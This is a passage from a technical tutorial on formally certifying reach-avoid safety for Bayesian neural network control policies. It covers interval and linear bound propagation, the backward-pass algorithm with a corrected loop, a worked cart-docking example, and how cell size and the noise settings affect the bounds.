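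One such pass costs about as much as four ordinary evaluations of the network, according to Wicker and colleagues.

For a single unit, the IBP limits are exact, because each weight and each input appears only once in the sum. The looseness starts when several units share an input, because IBP bounds the next layer as if their outputs were unrelated, although the same $x$ produced all of them. For a network with one hidden layer and a cell shrunk to a single point, IBP gives the exact range of each output coordinate over the weight interval, because the input is fixed and no two hidden units share a weight. With two hidden layers the range is no longer exact, because the units of the second layer share all the weights of the first.

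### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation (LBP) bounds each unit's value above and below by linear functions of the inputs and weights, instead of by constants. The bounds therefore keep track of how the unit depends on those inputs and weights.

Suppose two hidden ReLU units compute $W_1 x$ and $W_2 x$, with $x$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and both weights in $[0.9, 1.1]$. Both values are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. The output is the first minus the second, or $(W_1 - W_2)x$, which lies in $[-0.12, 0.12]$. IBP bounds each hidden unit by $[0.36, 0.66]$ and therefore bounds the difference by $[-0.30, 0.30]$.

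LBP handles the products with McCormick's inequalities. The lower one follows from the fact that $(W - W^L)(z - z^L)$ is never negative, and the upper one from the same fact about $(W^U - W)(z - z^L)$:

$$W^L z + z^L W - W^L z^L \;\le\; W z \;\le\; W^U z + z^L W - W^U z^L.$$

In the example this gives $W_1 x \ge 0.9x + 0.4W_1 - 0.36$ and $W_2 x \le 1.1x + 0.4W_2 - 0.44$. Subtracting, the output is at least

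$$-0.2x + 0.4(W_1 - W_2) + 0.08,$$

and the smallest value of this expression, at $x = 0.6$, $W_1 = 0.9$ and $W_2 = 1.1$, is $-0.12$. The upper limit comes out as $0.12$ in the same way, so here LBP recovers the exact range and IBP gives a box two and a half times as wide.

Activation functions need linear bounds too. If the input $\zeta$ of a ReLU lies between $-1$ and $1$, the ReLU lies between the constant 0 and the line $\tfrac12\zeta + \tfrac12$. At each layer, LBP substitutes the previous layer's bounds, choosing the lower or upper one according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a linear function of $x$ and all the weights. To minimise it over a box, we set each variable to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

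For weight matrices of a given size, the computation IBP needs grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers $K$, and the computation LBP needs grows in proportion to $K^2$. With one hidden layer the two formulas agree, but Wicker and colleagues measured LBP's running time at about five times IBP's. LBP usually gives tighter boxes. The intersection of the IBP and LBP boxes is also a valid output box.

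### From accepted intervals to a probability

If the posterior is a Gaussian with independent weights, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ for weight $j$, the probability of a weight interval is a product with one factor per weight:

$$P(\hat H) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_w} \frac12\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_j^U - \mu_j}{s_j\sqrt2}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w_j^L - \mu_j}{s_j\sqrt2}\right)\right].$$

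If the accepted intervals do not overlap, the certificate is $\eta^n$ times the sum of these products.

If they do overlap, the sum is no longer a valid bound. The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping intervals one dimension at a time, which needs care. The union of two overlapping boxes is usually not a box, and the smallest box around both contains weight vectors that neither test covered. A program therefore has to cut the union into separate boxes, or run the acceptance test again on the larger one. In the 2023 extension, Wicker and colleagues use a Bonferroni bound for this case. The standard inequality of that name is

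$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_i \hat H_i\Bigr) \;\ge\; \sum_i P(\hat H_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(\hat H_i \cap \hat H_j).$$

The intersection of two boxes is a box, so every term is again a product of erf factors. The inequality works well only when the intervals overlap slightly. Three nearly identical intervals, each with probability $p$, give a bound of about $3p - 3p = 0$, and four give a negative bound. Dropping intervals from the list keeps the bound valid, so when the intervals nearly coincide we should keep only the most probable one.

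With an HMC posterior the margin can be zero, so that each of the $M$ samples is its own interval. Steps 4 to 6 then test one network at a time, and the certificate is

$$\eta^n \cdot \frac{\text{number of accepted samples}}{M}.$$

If 430 of 500 samples pass for a cell of the puck, the certificate is $0.961 \times 0.86 \approx 0.83$. The calculation involves no integral or overlap, and the output box is loose only because the cell and the action box have width. In the 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues still expected to need Monte Carlo integration for such posteriors. The zero margin appears in the 2023 extension.

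The count is a proven bound only because the posterior consists of exactly the listed samples. If the posterior were a Gaussian and we drew 500 samples from it, each zero-width interval would have probability zero. The fraction of samples that pass would then be an estimate, and sampling error could make it too high.

### Why the margin is delicate

For a Gaussian posterior, the margin must be positive. It must make the weight interval wide enough to hold a useful share of the posterior probability, but narrow enough for the output box to fit in the target.

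The puck network has 554 weights and biases. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean contains a single weight with probability 95.4%. The probability that all 554 lie in their intervals is $0.954^{554}$, or about $6 \cdot 10^{-12}$. The middle column of the table gives this probability for other widths.

| Reach of the interval, in standard deviations | Probability, centred on the mean | Probability, centred on a typical sample |
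|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 \cdot 10^{-12}$ | $10^{-47}$ |
| 3 | 0.22 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

The last column gives geometric means over samples for the procedure as described, which centres each interval on a posterior sample and does far worse. In a typical sample, about 25 of the 554 weights lie more than two standard deviations from their means. An interval that reaches three standard deviations either side of such a weight misses at least 16% of that weight's probability, and these losses compound across weights. At this width, even the intervals around 10,000 accepted samples would have a total probability of only roughly $10^{-5}$. The proof does not require the centre to be a sample, so with a Gaussian posterior it makes sense to try the mean first.

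Intervals wide enough to be useful almost always overlap. At a reach of three standard deviations, two intervals centred on independent samples are disjoint only about 1% of the time, so an algorithm that assumes disjoint intervals relies on a condition that rarely holds.

The output box can be much wider than the spread of the output under the posterior. Suppose that the hidden units of the puck network all have the value 0.5, that their weights are known exactly, and that each weight and bias in the output layer has posterior standard deviation $s$. Each output is the sum of 50 weights times 0.5, plus a bias, so its posterior standard deviation is $s\sqrt{50 \times 0.25 + 1} \approx 3.7s$. If every weight and bias can move by $4s$, the IBP box must cover the case where they all move in the worst direction at once. It therefore extends $4s \times (50 \times 0.5 + 1) = 104s$ either side of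 the centre, which is 28 standard deviations of the output. Random errors in the 51 parameters mostly cancel, so networks with outputs near the edge of the box have almost no posterior probability, but the box still has to contain them.

With $s = 0.001$, the posterior spread of a position prediction is about 0.004, well under the cell width of 0.02 that Wicker and colleagues use for the puck. But the output box extends 0.104 on each side, more than five cells, before we add the cell's own width, the hidden-layer weights or the noise. LBP can't tighten this part, because the output is linear in the output-layer weights and the range is already exact.

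The reach needed to hold a given share of the posterior grows slowly with the number of weights. To hold 90%, an interval centred on the mean needs a reach of 3.7 standard deviations for 554 weights and 4.8 for a hundred times as many. The output box grows quickly, however, because every extra weight adds to the worst case. The alternative is to fix the reach and take more intervals. Wicker and colleagues write that the number of samples then has to grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. The product formula suggests that the number needed to cover a given share of the posterior grows exponentially with the number of weights, because the probability of each interval shrinks exponentially at a fixed reach.

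The margin should also differ between weights. Suppose half of the 554 weights have standard deviation 0.1 and the other half 0.2, and we use a margin of 0.3 for all of them. The margin is then 3 standard deviations for the first half and 1.5 for the second, and the intervals together have probability below $10^{-17}$ even when centred on the mean. The reach-avoid algorithm uses a single margin $\rho_w$, chosen by trial. The one-step papers scale the margin for each weight. Their pseudocode multiplies by the variance, but the 2023 experiments state margins in standard deviations, which is the sensible reading. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 2.5 times the variance is a margin of 0.025, only a quarter of a standard deviation. A later section describes a study on a car-like robot that varied the margin and the number of samples.

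### What the one-step papers certified

The 2020 paper's largest set of checks on a control-like problem concerns aircraft. The network takes four numbers describing an encounter between two planes and scores nine possible advisories, such as a fast climb or a fast descent (at least 1,500 feet per minute). It has one hidden layer of 512 units, and Wicker and colleagues trained it with variational inference to 91% accuracy. They bounded the probability that a network drawn from the posterior recommends a particular advisory for every encounter in a given region, and the probability that it recommends that advisory for none of them.

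| Property over the region | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a fast descent | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| Always a fast climb | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never a fast descent | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never a fast climb | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

The first two properties took 10,500 and 9,000 weight samples, and the other two took 2,000 each. LBP's gain is small here, and five times the computation is a lot for a backward pass that calls the subroutine for every cell at every step.

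For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, they used IBP to certify that more than half of 100 test images of handwritten digits had a probability above 0.9 of keeping their label under small changes. With 512 units per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. The permitted change per pixel was only 0.001 for the two-layer networks, compared with 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer.

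The 2023 extension applies the method to a whole state space, which is closer to what the backward pass does. The task is again collision avoidance, now with turns instead of climbs, and uses 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units. Wicker and colleagues cut the input space into 1.8 million boxes and computed a lower and an upper bound for each. They report that the probability of correct advice throughout the box is above 0.98 in 74% of the boxes and below 0.05 in about 21%. For the two strong-turn advisories, the share of safe boxes was 53% and 55%. The computation took 61 hours. Each bound took 0.544 seconds on average with a variational posterior and 0.073 seconds with HMC, where there are no overlaps to correct for.

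The extension also bounds the network's average output under the posterior, which determines its final decision. It multiplies the worst output for each weight interval over the input box by the interval's probability and adds the results, using the lowest possible output for all weights outside the intervals. If the output is the next-step bound and its lowest possible value is 0, this matches the previous section's rule that uses the smallest next-step bound, except for the noise factor.

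With this second kind of bound, they certified the correct class for 53.8% of 250 traffic-sign images, using a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters. The network was trained for robustness and reached 72% accuracy on a two-class task. Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy, but they could then certify none of the images.

However, the variational results in the extension are seriously inconsistent with the stated settings. The collision-avoidance networks use five weight samples and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights. An interval with that margin holds at most $0.9876^{1255} \approx 1.5 \cdot 10^{-7}$ of a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, wherever we centre it. Five such intervals hold less than $10^{-6}$, so these settings cannot give a certificate above 0.98. The paper's industrial regression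 tasks have the same problem, since ten samples with a margin of two standard deviations and about 1,000 weights cannot certify a probability of 0.7. The mismatch is even larger for the image networks, which have over 100,000 weights.

The settings and the results therefore can't both be right as printed. Either the experiments used much wider intervals, or the program computed the intervals' probabilities with a formula other than the erf product. If it used another formula, the reported numbers are not proven bounds. With a Gaussian posterior, no certificate can exceed the total probability of all the sampled intervals, accepted or not, so anyone who reuses the subroutine should compute that total first. The HMC results don't have this problem because their intervals have zero width and each sample carries its full share of the posterior.

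## Running the backward pass, with a worked example

Each one-step certificate gives one entry in the table of cell bounds, so the algorithm of Wicker and colleagues fills the table by looping over times and cells and computing a certificate for each pair. They present it for two probability ranges, from 0 to a threshold $v_1$ and from $v_1$ to 1, and note that more ranges work similarly. Weights in the lower range add nothing to the bound because the lower end of that range is 0, so the algorithm only has to look for weights in the upper range.

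### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are the posterior, the policy, the safe set, the goal, the partition $Q$ and the horizon $N$. The user also chooses the number of weight samples $n_s$, the weight margin $\rho_w$, a state margin $\rho_x$ and the noise level $\eta$. In slightly condensed form, and with one correction in line 2, the algorithm is:

```
 1  K[k][q] = 1 if q lies inside G, else 0, for all k from 0 to N
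 2  for k = N-1 down to 0:
 3      for each cell q outside G:
 4          v1 = largest K[k+1] within distance rho_x of q
 5          H = empty list
 6          repeat n_s times:
 7              draw w' from the posterior
 8              I = [w' - rho_w, w' + rho_w]
 9              X = output box for q, its actions, I and the noise box
10              if the smallest K[k+1] in X is at least v1:
11                  add I to H
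12          remove overlaps between the intervals in H
13          K[k][q] = v1 * eta^n * (posterior probability of H)
14  return K
```

Line 1 fills in the last row of the table and sets the goal cells to 1 at all times. These entries never change, so line 3 skips them. The loop as printed excludes only the goal, so a program that uses a regular grid over the whole arena must also skip every box that touches an obstacle and leave its entry at 0.

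The loop in **line 2** must run from $k = N-1$ down to 0. Both the 2024 article and Wicker and colleagues' 2021 paper run it from $k = N$ down to 1, but the lines inside it read $K_{k+1}$, so the first pass would need the row $K_{N+1}$, which does not exist. The last pass would fill in $K_1$, and the row $K_0$, which bounds the reach-avoid probability over the full horizon, would keep its starting values.

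The effect of copying the printed version depends on how the program handles the missing row. If it treats the row as zeros, $K_1$ holds the bounds for $N-1$ steps, and $K_0$ is 0 in every safe cell. These bounds are sound, so checking that they are not too high would not detect the mistake. If the program creates an extra row with the goal cells set to 1, every row shifts by one step, so $K_1$ holds the bounds for $N$ steps. Extending the loop to $K_0$ then gives a bound for $N+1$ steps, which can be too high.

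**Line 4** sets the threshold by widening the cell by $\rho_x$ on every side and taking the largest next-step bound in the widened region. The system moves only a short distance in one step, so the best cell nearby is a reasonable guess at where a good network would send it. If the threshold is 0, the entry is 0 whatever happens later, so the program can skip to the next cell. This avoids most of the computation in the first few backward steps, because only cells near the goal have a positive threshold.

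Lines 5 to 11 are the subroutine from the previous section, with the set of cells whose next-step bound is at least $v_1$ as the target. In line 10, any part of the output box outside $S$ and $G$ counts as 0. With an HMC posterior, the program should loop over all $M$ samples instead of drawing from them at random, because random draws would only give an estimate of the accepted share.

**Lines 12 and 13** turn the accepted intervals into a probability and write the table entry. Each entry depends only on the row for the next time step, so a program can compute all the cells in a row in parallel. It needs to keep only two rows in memory, unless the user wants the bounds for every time step.

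### Why any threshold gives a sound bound

The guess in line 4 can be bad without making the result wrong, because the proof for the cell bounds works for any choice of levels. If the threshold is $v$ and the accepted intervals have posterior probability $P(H)$, the proof gives, for every state $x$ in the cell,

$$V_k(x) \;\ge\; v\,\eta^n\,P(H).$$

A higher threshold gives each accepted network more credit but accepts fewer of them. Because the inequality holds for every $v$, we can try several thresholds and keep the highest result. This is safe because $P(H)$ is an exact probability. If it were a sampling estimate, the highest result would tend to be one that was too high by chance.

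Like any choice of levels, a single threshold can't give a better bound than the smallest-value rule on the same intervals. The two bounds are close if nearly all the successful networks have about the same smallest next-step bound and $v$ is near it.

### A one-weight example

The following example is made up and does not come from the published papers. A cart approaches a dock along a straight track, and $x$ is its distance from the dock in metres. At each step, a fixed braking policy reduces this distance to a fraction $w$ of its current value, plus some noise:

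$$x' = w x + v, \qquad w \sim \mathcal N(0.4,\ 0.05^2), \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0,\ 0.01^2).$$

The network has a single weight, which the model resamples at each step. The cart succeeds if it gets within 0.25 of the dock, so $G = [0, 0.25]$. A negative distance means a collision, and the track ends at 1, so $S = (0.25, 1]$. We divide $S$ into three equal cells: near $(0.25, 0.5]$, middle $(0.5, 0.75]$ and far $(0.75, 1]$. The horizon is $N = 2$.

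With $\eta = 0.99$, the noise box extends $\epsilon = 2.576 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0258$ on either side of the prediction. The state has one dimension, so the noise factor $\eta^n$ is 0.99.

For one weight we can find the sets of good weights exactly, without sampling. To illustrate sampling instead, suppose we are at time 1 in the near cell, the target is the goal, the margin is 0.02 and the first draw is 0.42. The weight interval is then $[0.40, 0.44]$, and the output box runs from $0.25 \times 0.40 - 0.0258 = 0.074$ to $0.5 \times 0.44 + 0.0258 = 0.246$. The box fits in the goal, so we accept the interval, which has posterior probability 0.288. If the next draw is 0.45, the interval is $[0.43, 0.47]$. The upper end of the output box is 0.261, which is outside the goal, so we reject the interval even though it contains some good weights.

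**One step before the end.** The row for time 2 is 1 for the goal and 0 for the other cells, so only weights that send the whole cell into the goal count. In the near cell, the state most likely to miss is 0.5, and the worst noise is $+\epsilon$. We need

$$0.5\,w + 0.0258 \le 0.25, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \le 0.4485.$$

This limit is 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, so 83.4% of the posterior lies below it. The cart must also not hit the dock, which sets a lower limit, but only about a billionth of the posterior lies below that. The bound is $0.99 \times 0.834 \approx 0.826$.

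In the middle cell, the condition at 0.75 is $w \le 0.2990$, which is 2.02 standard deviations below the mean. The posterior probability of this condition is 0.0217, and the bound is 0.0215. In the far cell, the condition at 1 is $w \le 0.2242$, and the bound is about 0.0002.

**Two steps before the end.** Now a weight can also be useful if it sends the cell somewhere other than the goal, as the row for time 1 has positive entries everywhere. For the far cell, the smallest-value rule sorts the weights into these groups:

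| Weights | Farthest cell they can reach | Smallest next-step bound | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w \le 0.2242$ | goal | 1 | 0.0002 |
| $0.2242 < w \le 0.4742$ | near | 0.826 | 0.9310 |
| $0.4742 < w \le 0.7242$ | middle | 0.0215 | 0.0688 |

The limits come from the worst state again, since a weight keeps the cart out of the middle cell if $w \times 1 + 0.0258 \le 0.5$. Higher weights have negligible probability. The bound is

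$$0.99 \times (0.0002 \times 1 + 0.9310 \times 0.826 + 0.0688 \times 0.0215) \approx 0.763.$$

From the middle cell, 2.2% of the posterior leads directly to the goal and almost all the rest leads to the near cell at worst, which gives 0.821. From the near cell, 83.4% leads to the goal and 16.6% leads back to the near cell at worst, which gives 0.961.

We can compute the true values in this example for comparison. For a given $x$, the next state is normal, with mean $0.4x$ and variance $0.0025x^2 + 0.0001$, so $V_1$ has a formula and $V_0$ needs only a one-dimensional numerical integral. In each cell, the worst state is the one farthest from the dock.

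| Cell | Bound $K_1$ | True $V_1$ at the worst state | Bound $K_0$ | True $V_0$ at the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.826 | 0.968 | 0.961 | above 0.999 |
| Middle | 0.021 | 0.099 | 0.821 | above 0.999 |
| Far | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.763 | 0.997 |

The gaps have different causes. In the first backward step, each bound depends only on the worst state, so the gap between the bound and the true value at that state comes entirely from how the method handles noise. The method requires each weight to succeed even with noise of $+2.58\sigma$, although a slightly worse weight would usually succeed with ordinary noise.

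Cell width matters more in the second step. A cart that starts at 1 typically lands near 0.4, from where it is almost certain to reach the goal. But the table has only one number for the whole near cell, 0.826, which is the value for a cart at 0.5. The rule therefore credits nearly every weight with 0.826 when the true value is close to 1. The next section shows how finer cells and a different $\eta$ change these numbers.

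### The same example with a single threshold

If we apply the published single-threshold rule to the far cell at time 0, using the table's row for time 1, the result depends on how far $\rho_x$ reaches.

With $\rho_x = 0.2$, the widened region includes only one more cell towards the dock, the middle one, and the threshold is 0.0215. Almost every weight passes the test, but their total probability is multiplied by only 0.0215, so the bound is about 0.02. With $\rho_x = 0.4$, the region includes the near cell and the threshold is 0.826. Then 93.1% of the weights pass, and the bound is $0.99 \times 0.826 \times 0.931 \approx 0.761$, almost as good as with the smallest-value rule. With $\rho_x = 0.6$, the region reaches the goal, so the threshold is 1. Only weights that send the cart straight from the far cell to the goal pass, and the bound drops to 0.0002.

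A user who runs the algorithm as published has to use the same $\rho_x$ at both steps and for every cell. The bounds at time 0 are then:

| Rule | Near cell | Middle cell | Far cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho_x = 0.2$ | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0 |
| $\rho_x = 0.4$ | 0.826 | 0.021 | 0.761 |
| $\rho_x = 0.6$ | 0.826 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| Best threshold for each cell | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0.761 |
| Smallest-value rule | 0.961 | 0.821 | 0.763 |

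No value of $\rho_x$ works for both the middle and the far cell. The far cell needs a reach of two cells, but the same reach from the middle cell includes the goal, so the threshold is 1 and nearly every weight fails the test. With $\rho_x = 0.4$, the algorithm certifies a probability of 0.76 for a cart that starts farther from the dock and 0.02 for a closer one, although both true probabilities are above 0.99.

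With $\rho_x = 0.2$, the far cell's bound drops from 0.02 to 0. In the first backward step, at time 1, the goal is outside the middle cell's reach, so the middle cell's threshold and bound are both 0. In the next step, the far cell therefore has no cell with a positive bound within its reach.

### Choosing the state margin and the number of levels

The margin $\rho_x$ is a guess at how far the system moves in one step. In the example, this distance depends on where the cart is, and the same is true of the puck. Wicker and colleagues limit each of the puck's velocity components to the range from −0.5 to 0.1, so in one step it can cross almost nine of their position cells along one axis, or not move at all. A single margin for all cells will be too small where the system moves quickly or too large where it moves slowly. They report that the heuristic worked well in practice and that other choices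 are possible.

The simplest fix is to try several thresholds for each cell. The output boxes don't depend on the threshold, so the program can compute them once, look up the smallest next-step bound in each, and then test many thresholds with almost no extra computation. But by then it has everything needed for the smallest-value rule, which removes both the threshold and $\rho_x$. I see no reason to keep the threshold in a new implementation, except to reproduce old results.

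If we want levels, for example to store less, we should assign each weight interval to a level using only its smallest next-step bound. The formal definition of the projecting weight sets also imposes an upper limit, and as we saw, this can make the bound worse when we add a level. Line 10 avoids this because its upper limit is 1. When we use only the smallest value, an extra level can only raise the bound. In the near cell of the example, one threshold gives 0.826, while two thresholds, at 0.826 and 1, give the full 0.961.

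Fixing the levels in advance also lowers the bound at every backward step, because the rule rounds each value down to the level below it. Consider the puck with levels at every multiple of 0.1, and suppose that every network sends every cell where it should go. One step from the goal, the bound is 0.961. The next step rounds this down to 0.9 and multiplies by 0.961, which gives 0.865. The following step rounds that down to 0.8, and the bound keeps falling until it reaches 0 after eleven steps. Without rounding, it would be 0.64. In general, levels spaced $\delta$ apart can lower the bound by up to $\delta$ per step, so a horizon of 50 steps needs a very fine spacing. Line 4 avoids this loss by taking its threshold from the table, so the cells that set the threshold count at their full value.

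### Cost and running time

If each of the $n$ state dimensions has $m$ cells, the backward pass computes about $N m^n$ one-step certificates. Each certificate requires $n_s$ interval passes through the network, plus a lookup of the cells that each output box touches. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of certificates by $2^n$, which is 16 for the puck.

Wicker and colleagues ran a parallel implementation on 90 logical processor cores (Intel Xeon 6230 at 2.1 GHz). Certifying a policy for 50 steps over the puck's four-dimensional state space took about 6 hours. Training the BNN and the initial policy took around 10 minutes, and synthesising a new policy took 8 hours.

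Six hours on 90 cores is 540 core-hours. If the partition had 30,625 cells, like the policy's lookup table, the run computed 1.5 million table entries at roughly 1.3 core-seconds each. If it tested 500 posterior samples per entry, each sample took about 2.5 milliseconds. The puck network has only 554 weights, so four evaluations need a few thousand arithmetic operations, which take microseconds. Arithmetic was therefore probably a small part of the running time, and a program that processes many cells and samples together should be much faster.

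If the policy does not change over time, the output box for a given cell and weight interval doesn't depend on $k$, so a program can compute all the boxes once and reuse them at every step. For the puck with 500 samples, this cuts the number of passes through the network by a factor of 50 and leaves only the lookups at each time step, but it requires storing about 15 million boxes with eight numbers each, or roughly one gigabyte. This would work for the puck's initial policies, which are tables with no time index, but not for policies from the synthesis algorithm, which may choose a different action at each time.

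The program can also stop early if it uses the smallest-value rule, a policy that does not change over time, and the same weight intervals at every step. Each entry in the table is then at least as large as the corresponding entry for the next time step. Once two consecutive rows are identical, all earlier rows will be the same too.

None of these savings changes the exponent. For the simulated ball robot in the 2021 experiments, which has eight state variables, a partition with 10 cells per dimension would have 100 million cells. At 1.3 core-seconds per entry, a single backward step would take 90 cores about 16 days. Wicker and colleagues therefore left undivided some variables of their simulated robots that did not matter for safety, such as the direction of a car's main sensor. The exponent then counts only the divided variables, but for the bound to remain valid, each cell must cover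 the full range of every undivided variable, which widens the output boxes. For the car, which has 23 state variables, they certified only a single step and did not attempt a backward pass over several steps.

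## How cell size and the other settings affect the bound

In the cart example, the method certified a probability of 0.763 for a cart that starts 1 metre from the dock, although the true probability is 0.997. Six features of the calculation can cause such a gap:

| Source of looseness | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst state in a cell | Neighbouring cells have very different bounds, and bounds rise when cells are split | Smaller cells where the bound changes quickly |
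| Box-shaped outputs | Simulated next states stay away from the corner of the output box that sets its smallest value | Linear bounds, smaller cells, narrower weight intervals |
| Discarded noise | Bounds stay low however small the cells are, and drop with every extra step from the goal | A different $\eta$, or several noise boxes |
| Uncovered weight mass | All sampled weight intervals together hold much less than the whole posterior | More intervals, better centres, a better margin |
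| Coarse levels | The same few numbers recur throughout the table | The smallest-value rule |
| Network depth | A deeper network predicts equally well but has lower bounds | More weight samples, narrower weight intervals |

Every run gives a sound bound, so a user can change one setting at a time and keep the highest bound found for each cell. With the smallest-value rule, a higher bound in one row can raise the bounds in the rows for earlier times but never lower them.

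### Splitting cells never lowers the bound under three conditions

Small cells tend to tighten the bound but take longer to process. Wicker and colleagues describe this trade-off without proving that smaller cells help. A proof is possible if:

- the program uses IBP and the smallest-value rule,
- the policy and $\eta$ stay the same,
- each part of a split cell uses the same weight intervals as the whole cell did.

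Let $K_k$ be the bounds for the old partition and $K'_k$ the bounds for the new one. We again use induction from $k = N$ downward to prove that $K'_k(q') \ge K_k(q)$ whenever the new cell $q'$ is part of the old cell $q$.

At $k = N$, any part of a goal cell is also a goal cell, so its bound is still 1. Every other old cell had a bound of 0, so the bounds of its parts cannot be lower.

Now suppose that the claim holds at time $k+1$. Take a weight interval $\hat H_j$ and let $X$ be its output box for $q$ and $X'$ its output box for $q'$. IBP takes the minimum and maximum of each product over a box of inputs and weights. On a smaller input box the minimum cannot be lower and the maximum cannot be higher. Adding the products and applying an increasing activation function preserves this, layer by layer, so $X'$ lies inside $X$. The same argument applies to the action box if the policy is a neural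 network. Therefore

$$m'_j = \min_{y \in X'} K'_{k+1}(z'(y)) \;\ge\; \min_{y \in X'} K_{k+1}(z(y)) \;\ge\; \min_{y \in X} K_{k+1}(z(y)) = m_j.$$

The first inequality is the induction hypothesis, and the second holds because $X'$ is part of $X$. States outside $S$ and $G$ count as 0 on both sides. The new bound sums the same interval probabilities, each multiplied by a value at least as large, which proves the claim.

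The proof doesn't require equal parts, or that we split every cell.

With an HMC posterior, the third condition holds automatically if the program tests all $M$ samples for every cell. With a Gaussian posterior, the program should store the list of weight intervals and reuse it, because drawing new intervals can lower a bound by chance.

LBP can break the first condition. Some implementations bound a ReLU from below by either 0 or its input, whichever fits the input's range better. For a range from −1 to 0.9, they use 0. If a smaller cell narrows the range to between −0.8 and 0.9, they use the input instead, and the lower limit drops from 0 to −0.8. To prevent this from loosening the final bound, each new cell can take the higher of its own bound and the bound of the old cell that contained it, because both are sound for every state in the new cell.

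### Why splitting can hurt with the neighbourhood threshold

The published algorithm sets its threshold to the highest next-step bound within a distance $\rho_x$ of the cell. Splitting cells raises some next-step bounds, which can raise the threshold, so weight intervals that passed the test before may now fail it.

In the cart example, halving the cells lowers the bound for carts that start relatively close to the dock. With $\rho_x = 0.4$ and three cells, the threshold for the far cell at time 0 is 0.826, and the bound is 0.761. When all three cells are halved, the nearer half of the far cell covers distances from 0.75 to 0.875, and its neighbourhood extends down to 0.35. The neighbourhood now includes the cell from 0.25 to 0.375, which has a next-step bound of 0.990. Only 49% of the weights send this whole half that close to the dock, so its bound is $0.99 \times 0.990 \times 0.493 \approx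 0.483$.

Fixed levels cause the same problem if each level has an upper limit. Splitting a cell may raise the bounds of some destinations of a weight interval past that limit and leave others below it, so the interval no longer belongs to any level. Splitting does not cause this problem if we use only the smallest next-step bound and round it down to the nearest level, because rounding down preserves order.

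### The cart example with smaller cells

With six cells instead of three, $\eta = 0.99$ and the smallest-value rule, the bounds are:

| Cell | $K_1$, three cells | $K_1$, six cells | $K_0$, three cells | $K_0$, six cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.826 | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.961 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.021 | 0.203 | 0.821 | 0.982 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.821 | 0.965 |
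| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.763 | 0.896 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.763 | 0.800 |

One step before the end, the bound rises only for the nearer half of each old cell. The farther half keeps the old bound because it contains the old cell's worst state. Two steps before the end, the bound rises for every cell because more weights now lead to a cell with a high bound.

The last cell gains only 0.037 and now has the lowest bound. A cart that starts at 1 typically lands near 0.4, just past the cut at 0.375, so most weights still get 0.826. A cut in a better place is worth more than several extra cells:

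| Partition of the safe set | Cells | Bound for a cart starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal cells | 3 | 0.763 |
| Near cell cut at 0.375 | 4 | 0.788 |
| Near cell cut at 0.45 | 4 | 0.858 |
| Six equal cells | 6 | 0.800 |
| Twelve equal cells | 12 | 0.884 |
| Twenty-four equal cells | 24 | 0.918 |
| Limit of ever smaller cells | | 0.941 |
| True probability | | 0.997 |

A single cut at a distance of 0.45 gives a better bound than halving every cell. It separates the distances at which the cart is nearly certain to dock on the next step from those at which the bound is already falling. With 69% of the weights, the cart stays on the side where docking is nearly certain.

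### What smaller cells cannot recover

The bounds in the last table approach 0.941 instead of 0.997 because of how the method treats noise. To see what the limit is, define a function $W_k$ on individual states, with no cells at all:

$$W_N(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x),$$

$$W_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\; \eta^n \int \inf_{\gamma \in B} W_{k+1}\bigl(f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma\bigr)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

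This formula is the exact recursion with only the two noise steps of the soundness proof applied, so $W_k(x) \le V_k(x)$. No partition can give a bound above $W_k$, because an interval's output box contains every next state that weights in the interval and noise in the noise box can produce from $x$. The smallest value over that output box is therefore at most the infimum in the formula.

At $x = 0.5$, one step before the end, $W_1$ is 0.826 and the true value is 0.968. The cell that ends at 0.5 therefore has the bound 0.826 in every row of the last table except the row of true values. If halving the cells doesn't change a bound, the other settings are worth checking.

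The easiest setting to change is $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.95$ the noise box reaches only $1.96\sigma$, and the cart moves from 0.5 into the goal if its weight satisfies $w \le 0.4608$. These weights make up 88.8% of the posterior, so the bound is $0.95 \times 0.888 \approx 0.844$. The best value of $\eta$ for this state is about 0.964, which gives 0.846.

Using 0.95 everywhere, however, lowers the near cell's bound at time 0 from 0.961 to 0.933, because most weights there succeed with either noise box and the smaller factor only reduces the bound. The proof for one backward step does not depend on the $\eta$ of any other step or cell, so a program can try several values for each step and cell and keep the best result. With 0.95 at time 1 and 0.99 at time 0, the bounds are 0.964 for the near cell and 0.780 for the far cell, both higher than with 0.99 throughout.

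A stronger remedy is to cut the noise box into smaller boxes $B_1, \dots, B_s$ and take the worst noise in each one separately. If $m_{j,l}$ is the smallest next-step bound for weight interval $j$ and noise in $B_l$, the rule becomes

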